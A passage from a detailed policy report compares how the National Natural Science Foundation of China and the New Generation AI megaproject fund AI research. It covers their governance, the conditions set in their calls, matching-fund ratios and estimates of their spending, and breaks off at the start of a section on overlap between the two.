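# How the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the Science and Technology Innovation 2030 megaproject divide AI research funding

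## What the two programmes are and who runs them

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) and the New Generation Artificial Intelligence major project (the AI megaproject) are two of the programmes China's central government uses to fund research on artificial intelligence (AI). NSFC is a permanent foundation that gives grants across the sciences, with AI as one of many disciplines. The AI megaproject covers only AI and began under Science and Technology Innovation 2030, a wider scheme of large state projects.

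The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) supervises NSFC. It also launched the megaproject and wrote its early calls. A call (申报指南) is the guide that a programme publishes for each funding round, listing the subjects it will fund and the terms. The megaproject's place in the state is harder to establish than NSFC's, because its name and management have both changed since 2022 and there is little public information about the change.

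### The 2014 reform

Both programmes owe their present place to a reform that the State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2014. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, a study from an American policy institute, describe how it folded hundreds of overlapping and underperforming programmes into five groups:

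- NSFC, for basic and applied research.
- National Science and Technology Major Projects, or megaprojects, for breakthroughs in key technologies.
- The National Key R&D Program, for targeted projects that serve social and economic welfare.
- Guiding funds, which put capital into start-ups and growing smaller firms.
- The Bases and Talents Program, which supports research centres and tries to attract scientists to China.

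The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) gives much the same motive in *China's Science and Technology Innovation Policies* (2026), saying that the government wanted to reduce fragmentation and waste. JST says the merging of programmes began in 2015.

The National Key R&D Program is a third programme that often appears alongside the two compared here. It absorbed the 863 Program, a high-technology scheme that began in 1986 after four members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote to Deng Xiaoping, and the 973 Program, formally the National Basic Research Program. The reform therefore put a good part of basic research into a programme of directed projects, rather than giving NSFC a monopoly on it.

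MOST, the state planning commission and the Ministry of Finance defined the megaprojects in *国家科技重大专项（民口）管理规定* (2017), their rules for civilian ones. A megaproject is meant to complete major strategic products, key generic technologies and large engineering works within a set time. Proposals come mainly from the top down, and the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council approve them. The ministries wrote these rules for an earlier generation of megaprojects, under a plan that ran from 2006 to 2020, when the AI programme did not yet have the title of megaproject.

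### NSFC and its AI code

The government founded NSFC in 1986. Colvin and colleagues quote its purpose as "research promotion, talent fostering, and infrastructure construction for basic research". Most awards go to scientists at universities and government institutes. The largest scheme, the General Program, took 43 percent of NSFC's spending in 2018.

In November 2024 Premier Li Qiang signed revised regulations that form the fund's legal basis, which Xinhua summarised in *China revises regulations concerning use of natural science fund* (2024). The fund pays for basic research and helps train researchers and build teams. The money comes mainly from the central budget, though the regulations encourage companies and other organisations to co-fund. Colvin and colleagues include applied research in their description of NSFC, but it does not appear in Xinhua's summary.

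NSFC sorts its work by discipline. It has departments for broad fields, offices within each department, and a code for every research topic, and each award in its public database carries one of these codes. AI has the code F06, in the Third Office of the Department of Information Sciences. As of the 2018 awards, F06 had seven sub-codes: foundations of AI (F0601), machine learning (F0602), machine perception and pattern recognition (F0603), natural language processing (F0604), knowledge representation (F0605), intelligent systems and their applications (F0606), and AI inspired by cognitive science and neuroscience (F0607).

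F06 is a convenient but imperfect marker of AI research. Colvin and colleagues tested its sub-codes against the definition of AI that the United States government uses for its own budget. They accepted the first five, but judged that most of the subjects under F0606 and F0607 belonged elsewhere, such as in robotics or computing hardware. They found practically no AI in a neighbouring code, F07, which covers cross-disciplinary information science. Other parts of NSFC may fund work that uses AI under other codes.

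### The AI megaproject up to 2022

The State Council (2017) issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017. It argued that the leading developed countries were treating AI as a strategic technology and trying to take control of the next round of international competition, and that China had to build its own first-mover advantage. An implementation plan for a major AI project followed, and the calls for proposals are based on that plan.

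A consultation draft of the first call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, had three parts: basic theory, core technologies for major national needs, and intelligent chips and systems. The work was to run from 2018 to 2020. The basic theory part came first and had seven topics, with one or two projects for each. The topics included new neural network models, perception that keeps working when its surroundings change, and causal inference across different media. This part was meant to produce theory that might change the paradigm of AI research, an odd aim for the first part of a programme for directed development.

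MOST compiled the later calls itself. Its 2020 call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, and the calls of the same title for 2021 and 2022 share the overall aim of continuously innovating in AI technology and integrating it deeply with the economy and society. The ministry planned work at four levels: basic theory, supporting systems, key technologies and applications. Each call lists numbered tasks with required research content and measurable targets.

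The notice for the 2021 call shows the old management arrangements most clearly. MOST (2021) issued it in its own name and cited both the 2017 plan and the 2014 reform. A "professional agency" (专业机构), which handles projects on a ministry's behalf, received the applications and organised the reviews. Applicants with questions about substance were to telephone MOST's High Technology Research and Development Center, which soon afterwards came under different control.

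### What the 2023 reorganisation changed

In March 2023 the Party and the State Council reorganised the government's scientific administration. Xiao Jie (2023) explained the State Council's part of the plan to the national legislature in *关于国务院机构改革方案的说明*. He attributed the changes to severe technological competition, "external containment and suppression" of China, and the leadership's wish for a clearer chain of command for work on core technologies. The legislature approved the plan on 10 March, largely as drafted, according to *国务院机构改革方案 (State Council Institutional Reform Plan) Approved by the National People's Congress* (2023).

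One change made a new Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, the highest authority in science policy, with jurisdiction over MOST (Qian 2023, *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System*). The other changes reduced MOST's responsibilities, as set out in the passage of the plan that the *People's Daily* printed as *重新组建科学技术部* (2023). MOST kept strategy, policy and oversight but gave up planning for agricultural technology, social development and high-technology industry, the last of which went to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

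The plan left NSFC's legal position unchanged, with the foundation "still" (仍) under MOST's management. But it added to NSFC's workload by transferring two of MOST's project-management bodies to it, including the High Technology Research and Development Center, which had answered questions about the AI megaproject in 2021.

The consequences for the AI megaproject are less clear. The plan left MOST responsible for National Science and Technology Major Projects in general. It also "adjusted" (调整) the ministry's duty to coordinate the central research programmes and their funds, but did not specify how. The public record does not show whether the transferred centre still does any work for the megaproject. If it does, NSFC staff are handling applications to a programme that supposedly does the opposite of what NSFC does.

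### The new name and the responsible unit

The AI megaproject is now called the "New Generation AI National Science and Technology Major Project" (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项). Official usage suggests that the name changed gradually across the whole Innovation 2030 scheme. In March 2025, a Ministry of Finance report covered in Liu's *增长5.7%!科学技术支出11505亿元* still used "Science and Technology Innovation 2030 major projects". Late that year, a call for the new materials megaproject gave both names, with the old one in brackets.

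The eligibility rules also suggest that the government has folded the Innovation 2030 projects into the older class of National Science and Technology Major Projects. In 2021 MOST listed the two as separate categories when it limited how many projects one person could hold. The 2026 rules, as NYU Shanghai summarised them in *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), list only the Major Projects, alongside the National Key R&D Program.

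MOST's name also no longer appears at the top of the AI call. A "special office" (专项办公室) of the megaproject compiled *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, the call for the first public batch of 2026 projects. Applications were open in June 2026.

| Call | Compiled by | Research directions | Tasks | Is basic theory one of the directions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MOST | 4 | 22 | Yes |
| 2021 | MOST | 4 | 21 | Yes |
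| 2022 | MOST | 5 | 16 | Yes |
| 2026, first public batch | Special office | 4 | 6 | No |

The comparison needs some care because the 2026 guide covers one batch of tasks, and the special office may issue or assign others separately. The aim has grown, however, and the office now wants Chinese AI theory, technology and application to reach a world-leading level overall. It lists national defence among the areas of use and adds the goal of a fairly complete body of AI law and ethical norms.

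The office also refers twice to a "responsible unit" (主责单位), the body answerable for carrying out a national research programme. The fullest public account of such a body's duties is in the 2024 rules for the National Key R&D Program, *国家重点研发计划管理暂行办法*, issued by MOST and the Ministry of Finance. MOST collects ideas for new programmes and submits a proposal for approval that already names a responsible unit. The responsible unit then writes the implementation plan, including a budget estimate and the choice of professional agency, and the two ministries review it. Once the plan is approved, the responsible unit publishes the annual calls, decides which projects to fund and answers for the results. The professional agency receives applications, runs the expert reviews and monitors progress. MOST checks the programme at key points and conducts the final acceptance.

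Several bodies are in charge of programmes within the Key R&D Program, including NSFC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. NSFC's programmes cover basic and applied basic research, and it issued detailed rules for them in January 2025 (NSFC, 2025). The ministry's programmes lean towards emerging industries. The ministry also runs the new-materials megaproject, which shows that a ministry other than MOST can be in charge of a megaproject that began under Innovation 2030. In its notice for that megaproject, *关于组织申报重点新材料研发及应用国家科技重大专项（科技创新2030重大项目）2026年度项目的通知*, the ministry told applicants to use the national online system on MOST's website, and it sent a copy of the notice to one of MOST's departments.

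No public document appears to identify the body responsible for the AI megaproject. The special office does not name it in the 2026 call, and NYU Shanghai lists only the office itself as sponsor. One phrase in the call suggests that the body is a laboratory or research institute rather than a ministry. Teams that build "scientific agents", AI systems that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results, must deploy them on the responsible unit's own "interdisciplinary scientific discovery system", and ministries do not usually operate such systems. The Key R&D rules do allow a general contractor to lead a programme in place of a government department, but they were written for a different programme, so this remains an inference.

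MOST's present role also has to be inferred, because no published text assigns the roles of overseeing and running the megaproject for AI. The ministry kept its general duties for megaprojects in 2023, so it probably still oversees this one, while the special office and the responsible unit run it.

### The usual summary

People tend to describe NSFC as funding basic research and the megaprojects as funding directed development. The official texts partly support this division. The 2024 regulations put basic research first among NSFC's purposes, and the 2017 rules tie megaprojects to products, technologies and engineering works.

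But a state can also direct basic research. Bai, Wu and Yang (2021), in *Evolution and Features of China's Central Government Funding System for Basic Research*, distinguish between basic research that starts from a scientist's curiosity and basic research that starts from an outside need, such as a national priority, though they add that there is no clear boundary between the two. China's government directs basic research when NSFC manages programmes under the Key R&D rules or a brain science megaproject outside the Key R&D programme.

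The summary therefore contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that NSFC funds AI theory while the megaproject funds products and systems. The second is that applicants choose the problem at NSFC, while the state chooses it at the megaproject. The first claim is already somewhat doubtful, because basic theory was a heading in the megaproject's 2018 draft and in its calls from 2020 to 2022. Whether the second holds depends on what each programme's calls require of applicants.

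## What each programme asks researchers to do

### The stated aims

The AI megaproject funds research as one means to an aim for the whole Chinese economy. In the 2026 call, the special office wants China to become a main world centre of AI innovation. It also wants world-leading theory, an industrial chain that runs from core technologies through supporting platforms to applications, and an industry that can compete with the best abroad. MOST was more cautious at first, describing in 2020 a two-step strategy of drawing level with the leaders and then moving ahead of them. It had dropped that phrase by the 2022 call.

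The nearest equivalent at NSFC is its Major Research Plan on explainable and generalisable AI. A Major Research Plan groups many grants around one scientific problem for about eight years. This one starts from faults in deep learning, the method behind most current AI: NSFC lists poor robustness, poor explainability and heavy dependence on data. It then sets three scientific questions:

- How does deep learning work? Researchers should explain how models depend on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training. They should also develop theory about what networks can approximate, how large their errors on new data will be, and when training converges.
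- How can AI combine rules with learning, so that it is accurate, explainable and general without large amounts of labelled data?
- How can new AI methods help to solve complex problems in the sciences?

NSFC also wants the plan to train researchers, which the special office does not list among the megaproject's aims.

The plan is still a national project. Its guide for the previous year, translated by Georgetown University's policy institute CSET as *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), gives its purpose as supporting China's "dominant (主导) position" in international competition in science and technology. Both programmes therefore serve that competition, but NSFC counts an explanation or a new method as progress, while the special office counts a working system that people use.

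### Open grants at NSFC

In the General Program, researchers choose their own topics. Under the scheme's rules, NSFC publishes a guide at least 30 days before applications open. The researcher writes a proposal, and the host institution checks and submits it. NSFC then picks at least three experts at random from its pool to review the proposal in writing, and a panel votes on it by secret ballot. A proposal needs a simple majority to pass. If most of the reviewers opposed it, two panel members can still sign a recommendation calling it highly original, but it then needs two thirds of the votes.

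Under the regulations that took effect in January 2025, reviewers judge proposals on scientific value, originality, social impact and feasibility. NSFC may not overrule them over a difference of academic opinion. A grant normally lasts four years. NSFC then checks that the final report and accounts are complete, but the scheme's rules do not provide for an expert review of the results.

NSFC now accepts practical needs as well as curiosity as a motive for research. Its 2026 notice tells applicants to label their work as one of two types. "Free exploration" starts from a scientist's curiosity or inspiration and does not aim to meet a present practical need. "Goal-oriented" basic research starts from the needs of the economy, society or the state. Bai, Wu and Yang drew nearly the same distinction between two kinds of basic research. NSFC is testing separate reviews for the two types in several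 schemes, including the General Program.

### Directed grants at NSFC

NSFC also runs programmes in which it chooses the subjects. For Key Program grants, an expert panel votes on which research fields to list in the guide. For the Major Program, NSFC invites suggestions from the public, chooses a field, and accepts only joint proposals with up to five linked sub-projects. It also runs a joint fund with companies, which lists each research direction under the relevant company's name. One 2026 direction, under China National Petroleum Corporation, is controlling the structure and properties of a class of plastics.

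A Major Research Plan takes longer to set up. NSFC's rules give this order:

1. An NSFC department consults scientists and proposes an idea. An advisory committee examines it, and NSFC's governing council votes on it in competition with other ideas.
2. A drafting group writes a full proposal, and the council votes again. If the proposal passes, NSFC appoints a guiding group of seven to nine experts from different institutions.
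3. The guiding group writes the implementation plan and suggests research directions each year. NSFC publishes a call from these suggestions.
4. Applicants pick a direction and write a proposal.
5. At least five randomly chosen peers review each proposal. The best go to a panel of at least 13 experts, where applicants for the larger grants must defend their proposals in person. The panel votes by secret ballot.

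The guiding group has a lot of power. It suggests the directions, and the panel that picks the winners should come mainly from its members. It can also meet separately and decide to fund a project it thinks needs special treatment. The main safeguard is that members may not apply for the plan's ordinary research grants while they serve.

At the fourth step, applicants to the AI plan still write their own title, scientific aims, research content, methods and budget, as long as they explain how the work helps to answer the plan's questions. When a project ends, peers review its results, its contribution to the wider plan, the people it trained, its international exchanges and its spending.

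The AI plan's 2026 round offers about five "key support" grants across seven directions and about four larger "integration" grants across four directions. It has no "fostering" grants, which are small awards for original ideas that still need a clear research approach. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) describes four other plans in detail, and all four offer fostering grants. NSFC probably now wants the AI plan to build on earlier results.

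### How a megaproject task becomes a project

The body that compiles the megaproject's call also writes the tasks. From 2020 to 2022, MOST told applicants to cover all the required content of a task and meet its goals, with some exceptions. For 2026, NYU Shanghai similarly tells its researchers that a project should cover every indicator in the guide. Applicants can choose the method and the team, and can usually divide the work into as many as five sub-projects among up to ten institutions.

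The calls explain how reviewers choose in less detail than NSFC's rules do, and they list no general criteria such as originality or scientific value. They do allow managers to fund competing teams when the best method is uncertain. Under the earlier calls, MOST could fund two proposals for the same task if they had similar scores and clearly different technical approaches. It would then assess both after a first stage and decide how to continue. For one task in 2026, the special office plans a "horse race" (赛马制), a contest in which three teams will work in parallel on tools to detect and repair false scientific claims generated by AI models. The other five tasks use ordinary open competition.

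To succeed, teams must meet their targets and, increasingly, fit into a larger system. In 2022 MOST gave teams working on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, only one year. It required them to take a common test on a platform it chose, and the results would help decide who received more money. The 2026 tasks are more like parts of one system than separate studies. Some teams will build scientific agents, others will supply data, and others will write the storage and programming software. Each team collecting data from large research facilities must normally add at least a petabyte a year to a shared platform. All six tasks last two years, compared with three to five for most earlier ones.

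MOST has sometimes let applicants set the problem, mostly in theory and science. In 2020 it opened a task on advanced machine learning theory to researchers born in 1980 or later, who could choose part of the subject and propose their own goals and targets. In 2022 it invited teams to apply AI to a major scientific question of their choice, with their own research plan and targets. The first public call of 2026 includes no similar option.

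The strict rule on targets depends on the type of programme, not the agency that runs it. In its 2026 call for the brain science megaproject, NSFC also requires each project to cover all the listed content and targets.

### Two promises about scientific agents

The first task in the 2026 megaproject call is for scientific agents. NSFC's plan includes a similar direction, which covers a platform where agents manage research data from collection to use, and specialised agents for scientific discovery. Because the subjects are so close, readers can usefully compare what each text requires applicants to promise.

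| | AI megaproject: scientific agents | NSFC: agent-driven data platform |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's choice | One of nine scientific fields; the method | Title, aims, content, methods and budget within the direction |
| Technical performance | At least 95% success on the field's main tasks | At least 97% success in assembling data pipelines, with at least 5 types of data and 200 processing operations |
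| Scientific results | At least 5 breakthroughs; research efficiency up by at least 200% | Agents that work on at least 3 kinds of scientific task |
| Users | At least 30,000 researchers | No target |
| Deployment | Open service on the responsible unit's system | No particular system |
| Duration | 2 years | 3 years |
| Matching funds | At least 4:1 | None |

An NSFC team could meet all of its targets in its laboratory. It might test its agents on NSFC's own examples: mathematical proofs in the proof checker Lean, the structures of proteins and sugars, and strategies for academic competitions. The megaproject team also needs 30,000 researchers to use its product. That may be manageable in disease diagnosis but looks harder in high-energy physics, another of the nine fields.

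Some of the megaproject's numerical targets are loosely defined. A 200% rise in efficiency means tripling it compared with "traditional" research, but the special office does not specify how to measure this. It also does not define a breakthrough. It plans to fund up to 18 projects, so if every project must meet every target, the task should produce up to 90 breakthroughs in two years. How difficult that is depends on what counts as a breakthrough. The teams also have to build the evaluation system for agents in their own field, which gives them some influence over how others measure their work.

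Both programmes set numerical targets, so the clearer difference is that some NSFC work has an explanation as its main product. One NSFC integration grant is for finding out why models improve regularly as they grow, a pattern known as scaling laws, and where that pattern stops holding. The team must test its explanation on models with at least a billion parameters, but reaching a score does not complete the work. None of the six megaproject tasks has an explanation of this kind as its main product.

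Other parts of NSFC's plan would fit the megaproject. An integration grant for AI in aerospace engineering requires the team to build at least three prototype engines with different levels of thrust and test them in real engine programmes. Another funds an AI model that reads pathology slides and requires the team to validate it in at least 100 medical institutions. NSFC offers 3 to 5 million yuan for each integration grant, which would hardly pay for three engines, so the winners presumably need an existing engine programme and other money. In the same guide, NSFC gives priority to original research and encourages basic exploration, which is difficult to reconcile with requiring a team to build engines.

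NSFC's targets are also binding. Under its regulations, a project leader who lowers the promised targets or changes the research direction without permission receives a warning, and NSFC withholds the money until the leader corrects the problem. If the leader does not, NSFC cancels the grant and recovers what it has paid. Serious cases can bring a ban of up to seven years. Applicants have most of their freedom before the award, when they help decide what they will promise.

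### Matching funds

Matching funds are money that a project must get from companies, local governments or other sources, specified in the calls as a ratio to the central grant. At 4:1, a team that receives a central grant of 10 million yuan must find another 40 million, so the grant pays for at most a fifth of the work.

The table counts the tasks at each minimum ratio in the four calls.

| Call | No ratio | 1:1 | 2:1 | 4:1 |
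|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2021 | 3 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 2026, first public batch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In 2020 MOST set no ratio for the five tasks in basic theory, 1:1 for the one chip task, and 2:1 for all other tasks. The 4:1 ratio first appeared in the 2021 call, for two farming tasks, one on a knowledge service for farmers and one on diagnosing animal diseases. That call again set no ratio for basic theory.

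In 2022 MOST explicitly required no matching funds for the two tasks in basic theory, the task in which scientists chose their own question, or a study of AI legislation. The other twelve tasks, including a shared computing platform for science, required matching funds at 2:1. For three years, MOST mostly asked for outside money where an outside body might want the product, and funded theory on its own.

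The 2026 call breaks with this pattern because all six tasks require matching funds of at least 4:1. The special office may have left theory out of this batch, but that would explain only part of the change. AI for science was already a subject in 2022, when scientists could pursue their own questions without matching funds and the shared platform needed 2:1. Comparable work now needs 4:1. Still, one batch does not prove that the megaproject has stopped fully funding theory.

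### Who can apply

On paper, the megaproject is open to more kinds of organisation than NSFC. In 2022 MOST accepted applications from research institutes, universities and companies registered in mainland China. It allowed only certain kinds of organisation to lead some tasks. For example, companies had to lead those on steelmaking and industrial inspection. NSFC grants go through registered host institutions, mainly universities, research institutes and other public-interest bodies, although the regulations also allow other organisations that meet state rules.

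NSFC's personal requirements are sometimes stricter than the megaproject's. In 2026, a megaproject leader must have a senior professional title or a doctorate, have been born in 1966 or later, and spend at least six months a year on the project. A doctorate can also be enough for NSFC's General Program, but NSFC's AI Major Research Plan requires a senior title and excludes postdoctoral researchers. A young scientist with a doctorate may therefore qualify to lead a megaproject team but not to apply to the plan. Both programmes also apply a joint limit on how many large projects one person can hold.

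Money is the harder barrier. A university group can apply to NSFC's AI plan without a paying partner, but for the first public megaproject batch of 2026 it needs a company, a local government or a wealthy institution to contribute four times the central grant. None of the four calls makes clear whether computing time or staff salaries count towards this ratio, which matters to a university with computers and staff but little spare cash. The rule probably favours large companies, well-funded laboratories and universities in rich provinces. It also favours subjects that outside funders already want to support, such as new drugs, over high-energy physics, although the special office lists both as priorities.

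## How much each spends on AI

NSFC has a much larger budget than the AI megaproject but spends most of it on other sciences, so the useful comparison is between NSFC's AI spending and the central government funding in a megaproject call. MOST published the call funding figures for several years. NSFC's AI spending is harder to find, and the outside analysts who tried to isolate it used data from 2018.

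### NSFC's whole budget

NSFC awarded 37.07 billion yuan ($5.38 billion) to 58,800 projects in 2025, an average of about 630,000 yuan per project. The totals come from a speech to the foundation by its director, Dou Xiankang, reported in Li (2026), *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding*.

In its accounts for the same year, *2025年度部门决算*, NSFC (2026) reports spending 43.98 billion yuan on the science fund. This is what it paid out during the year, including money for older grants. The lower figure covers only new awards, and NSFC seems to leave out the indirect costs of many of them, such as university overheads. It gives the direct costs of new General Program grants, 11.38 billion yuan, as 30.69 percent of the year's total, which implies a total of 37.07 billion. About a tenth of the fund's income that year, 4.6 billion yuan, came from outside the central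 budget, mainly from partners in joint funds.

NSFC as an agency spent even more, 63.8 billion yuan. The difference includes 3.4 billion for developing scientific talent, but 14.3 billion of the science spending is not itemised in the accounts. Some of it may be for national programmes that NSFC runs for the state.

The fund's 2026 budget is 41.86 billion yuan, 6.09 percent more than the 2025 budget of 39.46 billion. CGTN's *China boosts 2026 science funding, focusing on basic research* (2026) describes this as a rise on 2025 spending, but NSFC spent 40.11 billion yuan of central money on the fund that year, so the rise on actual spending is closer to 4 percent. The number of grants is growing much faster, so the average award will probably fall. Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* puts the total at nearly 70,000, with a large increase for young scientists.

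### The part that goes to AI

None of these totals shows how much NSFC spends on AI. The nearest thing to an AI budget is the money it awards under F06, its code for AI. In 2018 NSFC made 231 General Program awards under F06, worth 139 million yuan, or about 1.2 percent of that program's funding. It also made 223 awards to young scientists under F06, worth 55 million yuan.

Colvin and colleagues used NSFC's public database to add up the 2018 awards under the five sub-codes they counted as AI. The total was 210 million yuan ($32 million) across seven schemes, which made up about 70 percent of NSFC's direct research funding. Machine perception and pattern recognition received 90 million yuan of this, more than three times as much as machine learning. Foundations of AI received 37 million yuan.

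More recent figures should be available, because NSFC staff review the discipline's applications and awards. *Acceptance and Funding Status of Artificial Intelligence Discipline Projects* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2024 round. At its 2018 share of 1.2 percent of all new awards, F06 would have received about 460 million yuan in 2025, but this is probably an underestimate because AI's share has likely grown since then.

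According to the 2025 accounts, the whole Department of Information Sciences, which includes F06, received 1.24 billion yuan through the General Program and 844 million through the main scheme for young scientists. F06 therefore received less than 2.1 billion yuan from the two schemes, and probably much less, because the department also covers fields such as automation.

Automation is the obvious example of a field outside F06 that includes AI research. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a study from the Georgetown institute CSET, uses NSFC's statistics to report that automation received 219 million yuan from the General Program in 2018, more than AI did. Some, but not all, of that work uses AI. A medical team that trains a model to read scans might likewise apply under a medical code.

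### The megaproject's calls

The megaproject's figures are simpler, at least up to 2022, because MOST announced the total central funding for all the tasks in each call. The last column below adds the minimum matching funds that MOST required, assuming every task in a call received an equal share of the central funding.

| Call | Central money (million yuan) | Tasks | Average per task | Average with minimum matching funds |
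|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 | 16 | 54 | Not calculated |
| 2020 | 560 | 22 | 25 | 64 |
| 2021 | 534 | 21 | 25 | 74 |
| 2022 | 472 | 16 | 30 | 74 |
| 2026, first public batch | Not stated | 6 | Unknown | Unknown |

These sums are planned spending over the life of each project, usually three to five years in the earlier calls, rather than annual budgets, so several rounds of projects were probably under way at once in 2022. MOST published the winners of the 2018 call without the size of their grants, so Colvin and colleagues could treat the 870 million yuan only as a planned amount. Universities or government research institutes led all but two of the winning projects.

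Central government funding per call fell by almost half between 2018 and 2022, and basic theory probably lost more than the rest. If MOST divided the money equally among tasks, the seven theory tasks in the 2018 call would have received about 380 million yuan. Theory would then have received about 127 million in 2020, at most 76 million in 2021 and 59 million in 2022. Nobody outside the programme knows whether MOST did divide the money equally, but it would have had to favour theory heavily to prevent a decline.

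The known totals end in 2022. The special office's guide for the first public batch of 2026 gives the number of projects it may fund and the matching ratio, but no funding amount. With matching funds now at 4:1 or more, the megaproject could support much more research than in 2022 with the same central budget, or the same amount with a smaller one. Without a total, there is no way to tell which has happened.

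### How large the projects are

A typical NSFC grant is much smaller than the funding for a megaproject task. The average General Program award in 2025 was 493,900 yuan in direct costs, according to NSFC, and most awards in the main scheme for young scientists were 300,000 yuan. The average megaproject task in 2020 received about 25 million yuan of central money, equal to about 50 of those average General Program awards. Including matching funds, the average task was worth about 130 such awards in 2020 and about 150 by 2022.

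The average budget per task overstates how much more the megaproject gives individual researchers than the NSFC does, because a task can include several projects. In 2018 MOST planned up to 39 projects under 16 tasks. If it funded all 39, the average would be 22 million yuan per project, compared with 54 million per task. Several institutions may also share a project's money. If the maximum of ten divided 25 million yuan equally, each would have 2.5 million for the whole project, about five times a General Program grant.

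NSFC's directed grants are also much larger than its ordinary ones. In 2025 it offered up to 15 million yuan in direct costs for each Major Program project in information sciences and planned to fund six, according to its guide for that department. The subjects included using data to predict and respond to natural disasters. Such a project, with its linked sub-projects, is close to a megaproject task in size and organisation.

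NSFC's largest grants exceed the average megaproject task. They fund the most expensive projects to build new scientific instruments, which ministries and other large bodies nominate. Between 2016 and 2025, NSFC made 40 of these grants, averaging 89 million yuan each. There is no sign that many were for AI, but because of them, grant size is not a reliable way to tell the two programmes apart.

Only about 12 percent of applications for NSFC's small General Program grants succeeded in 2025, both overall and in information sciences. The evaluators NSFC hired suggested giving young scientists smaller awards if the budget could not grow fast enough, so that more applicants could win one.

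### Two counts for 2018

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that spending on AI systems in China would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not specify that this meant research spending or public money, but commentators often quoted her figure as if she had. Two American policy institutes then tried to work out how much the Chinese state spent on AI research. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the institutes were answering different questions.

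Colvin and colleagues wanted figures that officials could fairly compare with the American government's spending on civilian AI research, so they used the definition of AI in the American budget, which divides computing research into 11 categories. A project counts as AI only if it does not fit better in another category, such as robotics or large-scale data analysis. Because this test is strict, the American budget for 2020 listed $654 million under AI and another $319 million of AI research under other headings.

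For NSFC, this method gave the $32 million already described. For the megaproject, Colvin and colleagues read the descriptions of all 16 tasks in the 2018 call and counted ten as AI. They excluded tasks on sensor chips, on unmanned vehicles and other machines that handle objects, and on cooperation between people and computers. They divided the 870 million yuan equally among the 16 tasks, which gave about 540 million yuan ($82 million) for the ten AI tasks. They called this a very rough estimate.

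By these figures, the megaproject committed more than twice as much to AI in 2018 as NSFC did. This comparison understates NSFC's spending, because the count covered only about 70 percent of its direct funding. But even if AI made up the same share of the rest, NSFC's total would rise only to about 300 million yuan.

Five of the ten accepted tasks came from the basic theory part of the call. If the money was split equally, they would have received about 270 million yuan, roughly what NSFC spent on all kinds of AI under the same definition. The equal split is a guess, and 2018 was the largest call on record, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that NSFC pays for AI theory while the megaproject pays for products.

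Acharya and Arnold estimated, with low to moderate confidence, that the whole Chinese state, including local governments and the military, spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. They were more confident that it did not spend tens of billions.

Acharya and Arnold extrapolated this total. China's Ministry of Finance publishes totals for basic research, applied research, and development, but doesn't separate out AI. They therefore used NSFC's grants to estimate AI's share of basic research, and the National Key R&D Program to estimate its share of the other two. They multiplied these shares by the ministry's totals, then added a very uncertain allowance for defence. They left out megaprojects because the public data were too limited and uneven, although they recorded the AI megaproject's 870 million yuan in a note.

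Acharya and Arnold also warn readers not to cite their figures for single programmes on their own, since these were only inputs to a rough total. The inputs are still useful for explaining why the two studies differ:

- The two studies nearly agree about NSFC. Colvin and colleagues put AI at 1 percent of the NSFC money they examined, and Acharya and Arnold put it at 1 to 3 percent. The higher figure comes partly from a search for AI terms in the titles and abstracts of grants, which also found some projects with little real connection to AI. If it is about right, more than half of NSFC's AI money went to projects outside F06.
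- They disagree about the Key R&D Program. Colvin and colleagues found 61 projects with AI-related words in their descriptions but judged only 11 to be mainly about AI, or 0.7 percent of the money. Acharya and Arnold relied on the words themselves, including "smart" and "robot" for their upper estimate, and settled on 3 to 10 percent.
- Only Acharya and Arnold extrapolated. They applied the Key R&D share to 371.8 billion yuan of applied research and development, so each percentage point added more than $500 million. Colvin and colleagues refused to do this. They had chosen programmes already known to fund AI, and thought that the rest of the state's research budget might look quite different.

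A table in the study by Colvin and colleagues lists CSET's total as $211 to $452 million, but this is not CSET's estimate of China's AI spending, which is a few billion dollars. The total only adds up the figures for individual programmes, including the megaproject that CSET left out of its extrapolation.

The study by Colvin and colleagues is better for comparing NSFC with the megaproject because it applies one definition to both. But it covers only one year, and the megaproject's later calls were much smaller. The 2022 call offered only a little more than half as much central funding as the 2018 call, while NSFC's budget has grown. The megaproject may therefore no longer commit more to AI than NSFC does.

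### What is not public

The largest gap in the public data is the megaproject's spending since 2022. Even for the earlier calls, there is no public record of how much each winning team received, how much its partners actually contributed, or how much of the money it spent. Matching funds make the state's total contribution especially hard to calculate, because they may come from a local government, a state-owned company or a public university, which would make the "outside" money partly public too.

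NSFC publishes far more than the megaproject does, including individual awards, but projects may not spend all they are awarded. General Program projects that ended in 2025 had used 76 percent of their budgets on average. NSFC's accounts also do not separate AI from other subjects, and the 14.3 billion yuan without a line of its own could include AI research that a search of NSFC's grants would miss.

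The megaproject may also fund work that never appears in a public call, since the special office describes the 2026 tasks as a first batch of "public projects" (公开项目). The office has not published the number or value of any privately assigned projects, so they could be a minor addition to the public calls or the larger part of the programme.

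## Where the two overlap and how they are coordinated

NSFC and the AI megaproject have both funded work on AI theory, the use of AI in scientific research, and AI safety. In some cases they fund the same work, in others one programme builds on work the other has finished, and in others they fund different work under the same name. Sometimes all three happen within a single subject.

### Basic theory

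The first task in MOST's 2020 call was on neural networks modelled on the brain. To justify it, MOST cited the same faults in existing networks that NSFC cited for its Major Research Plan on explainable AI, as well as those networks' heavy energy use.

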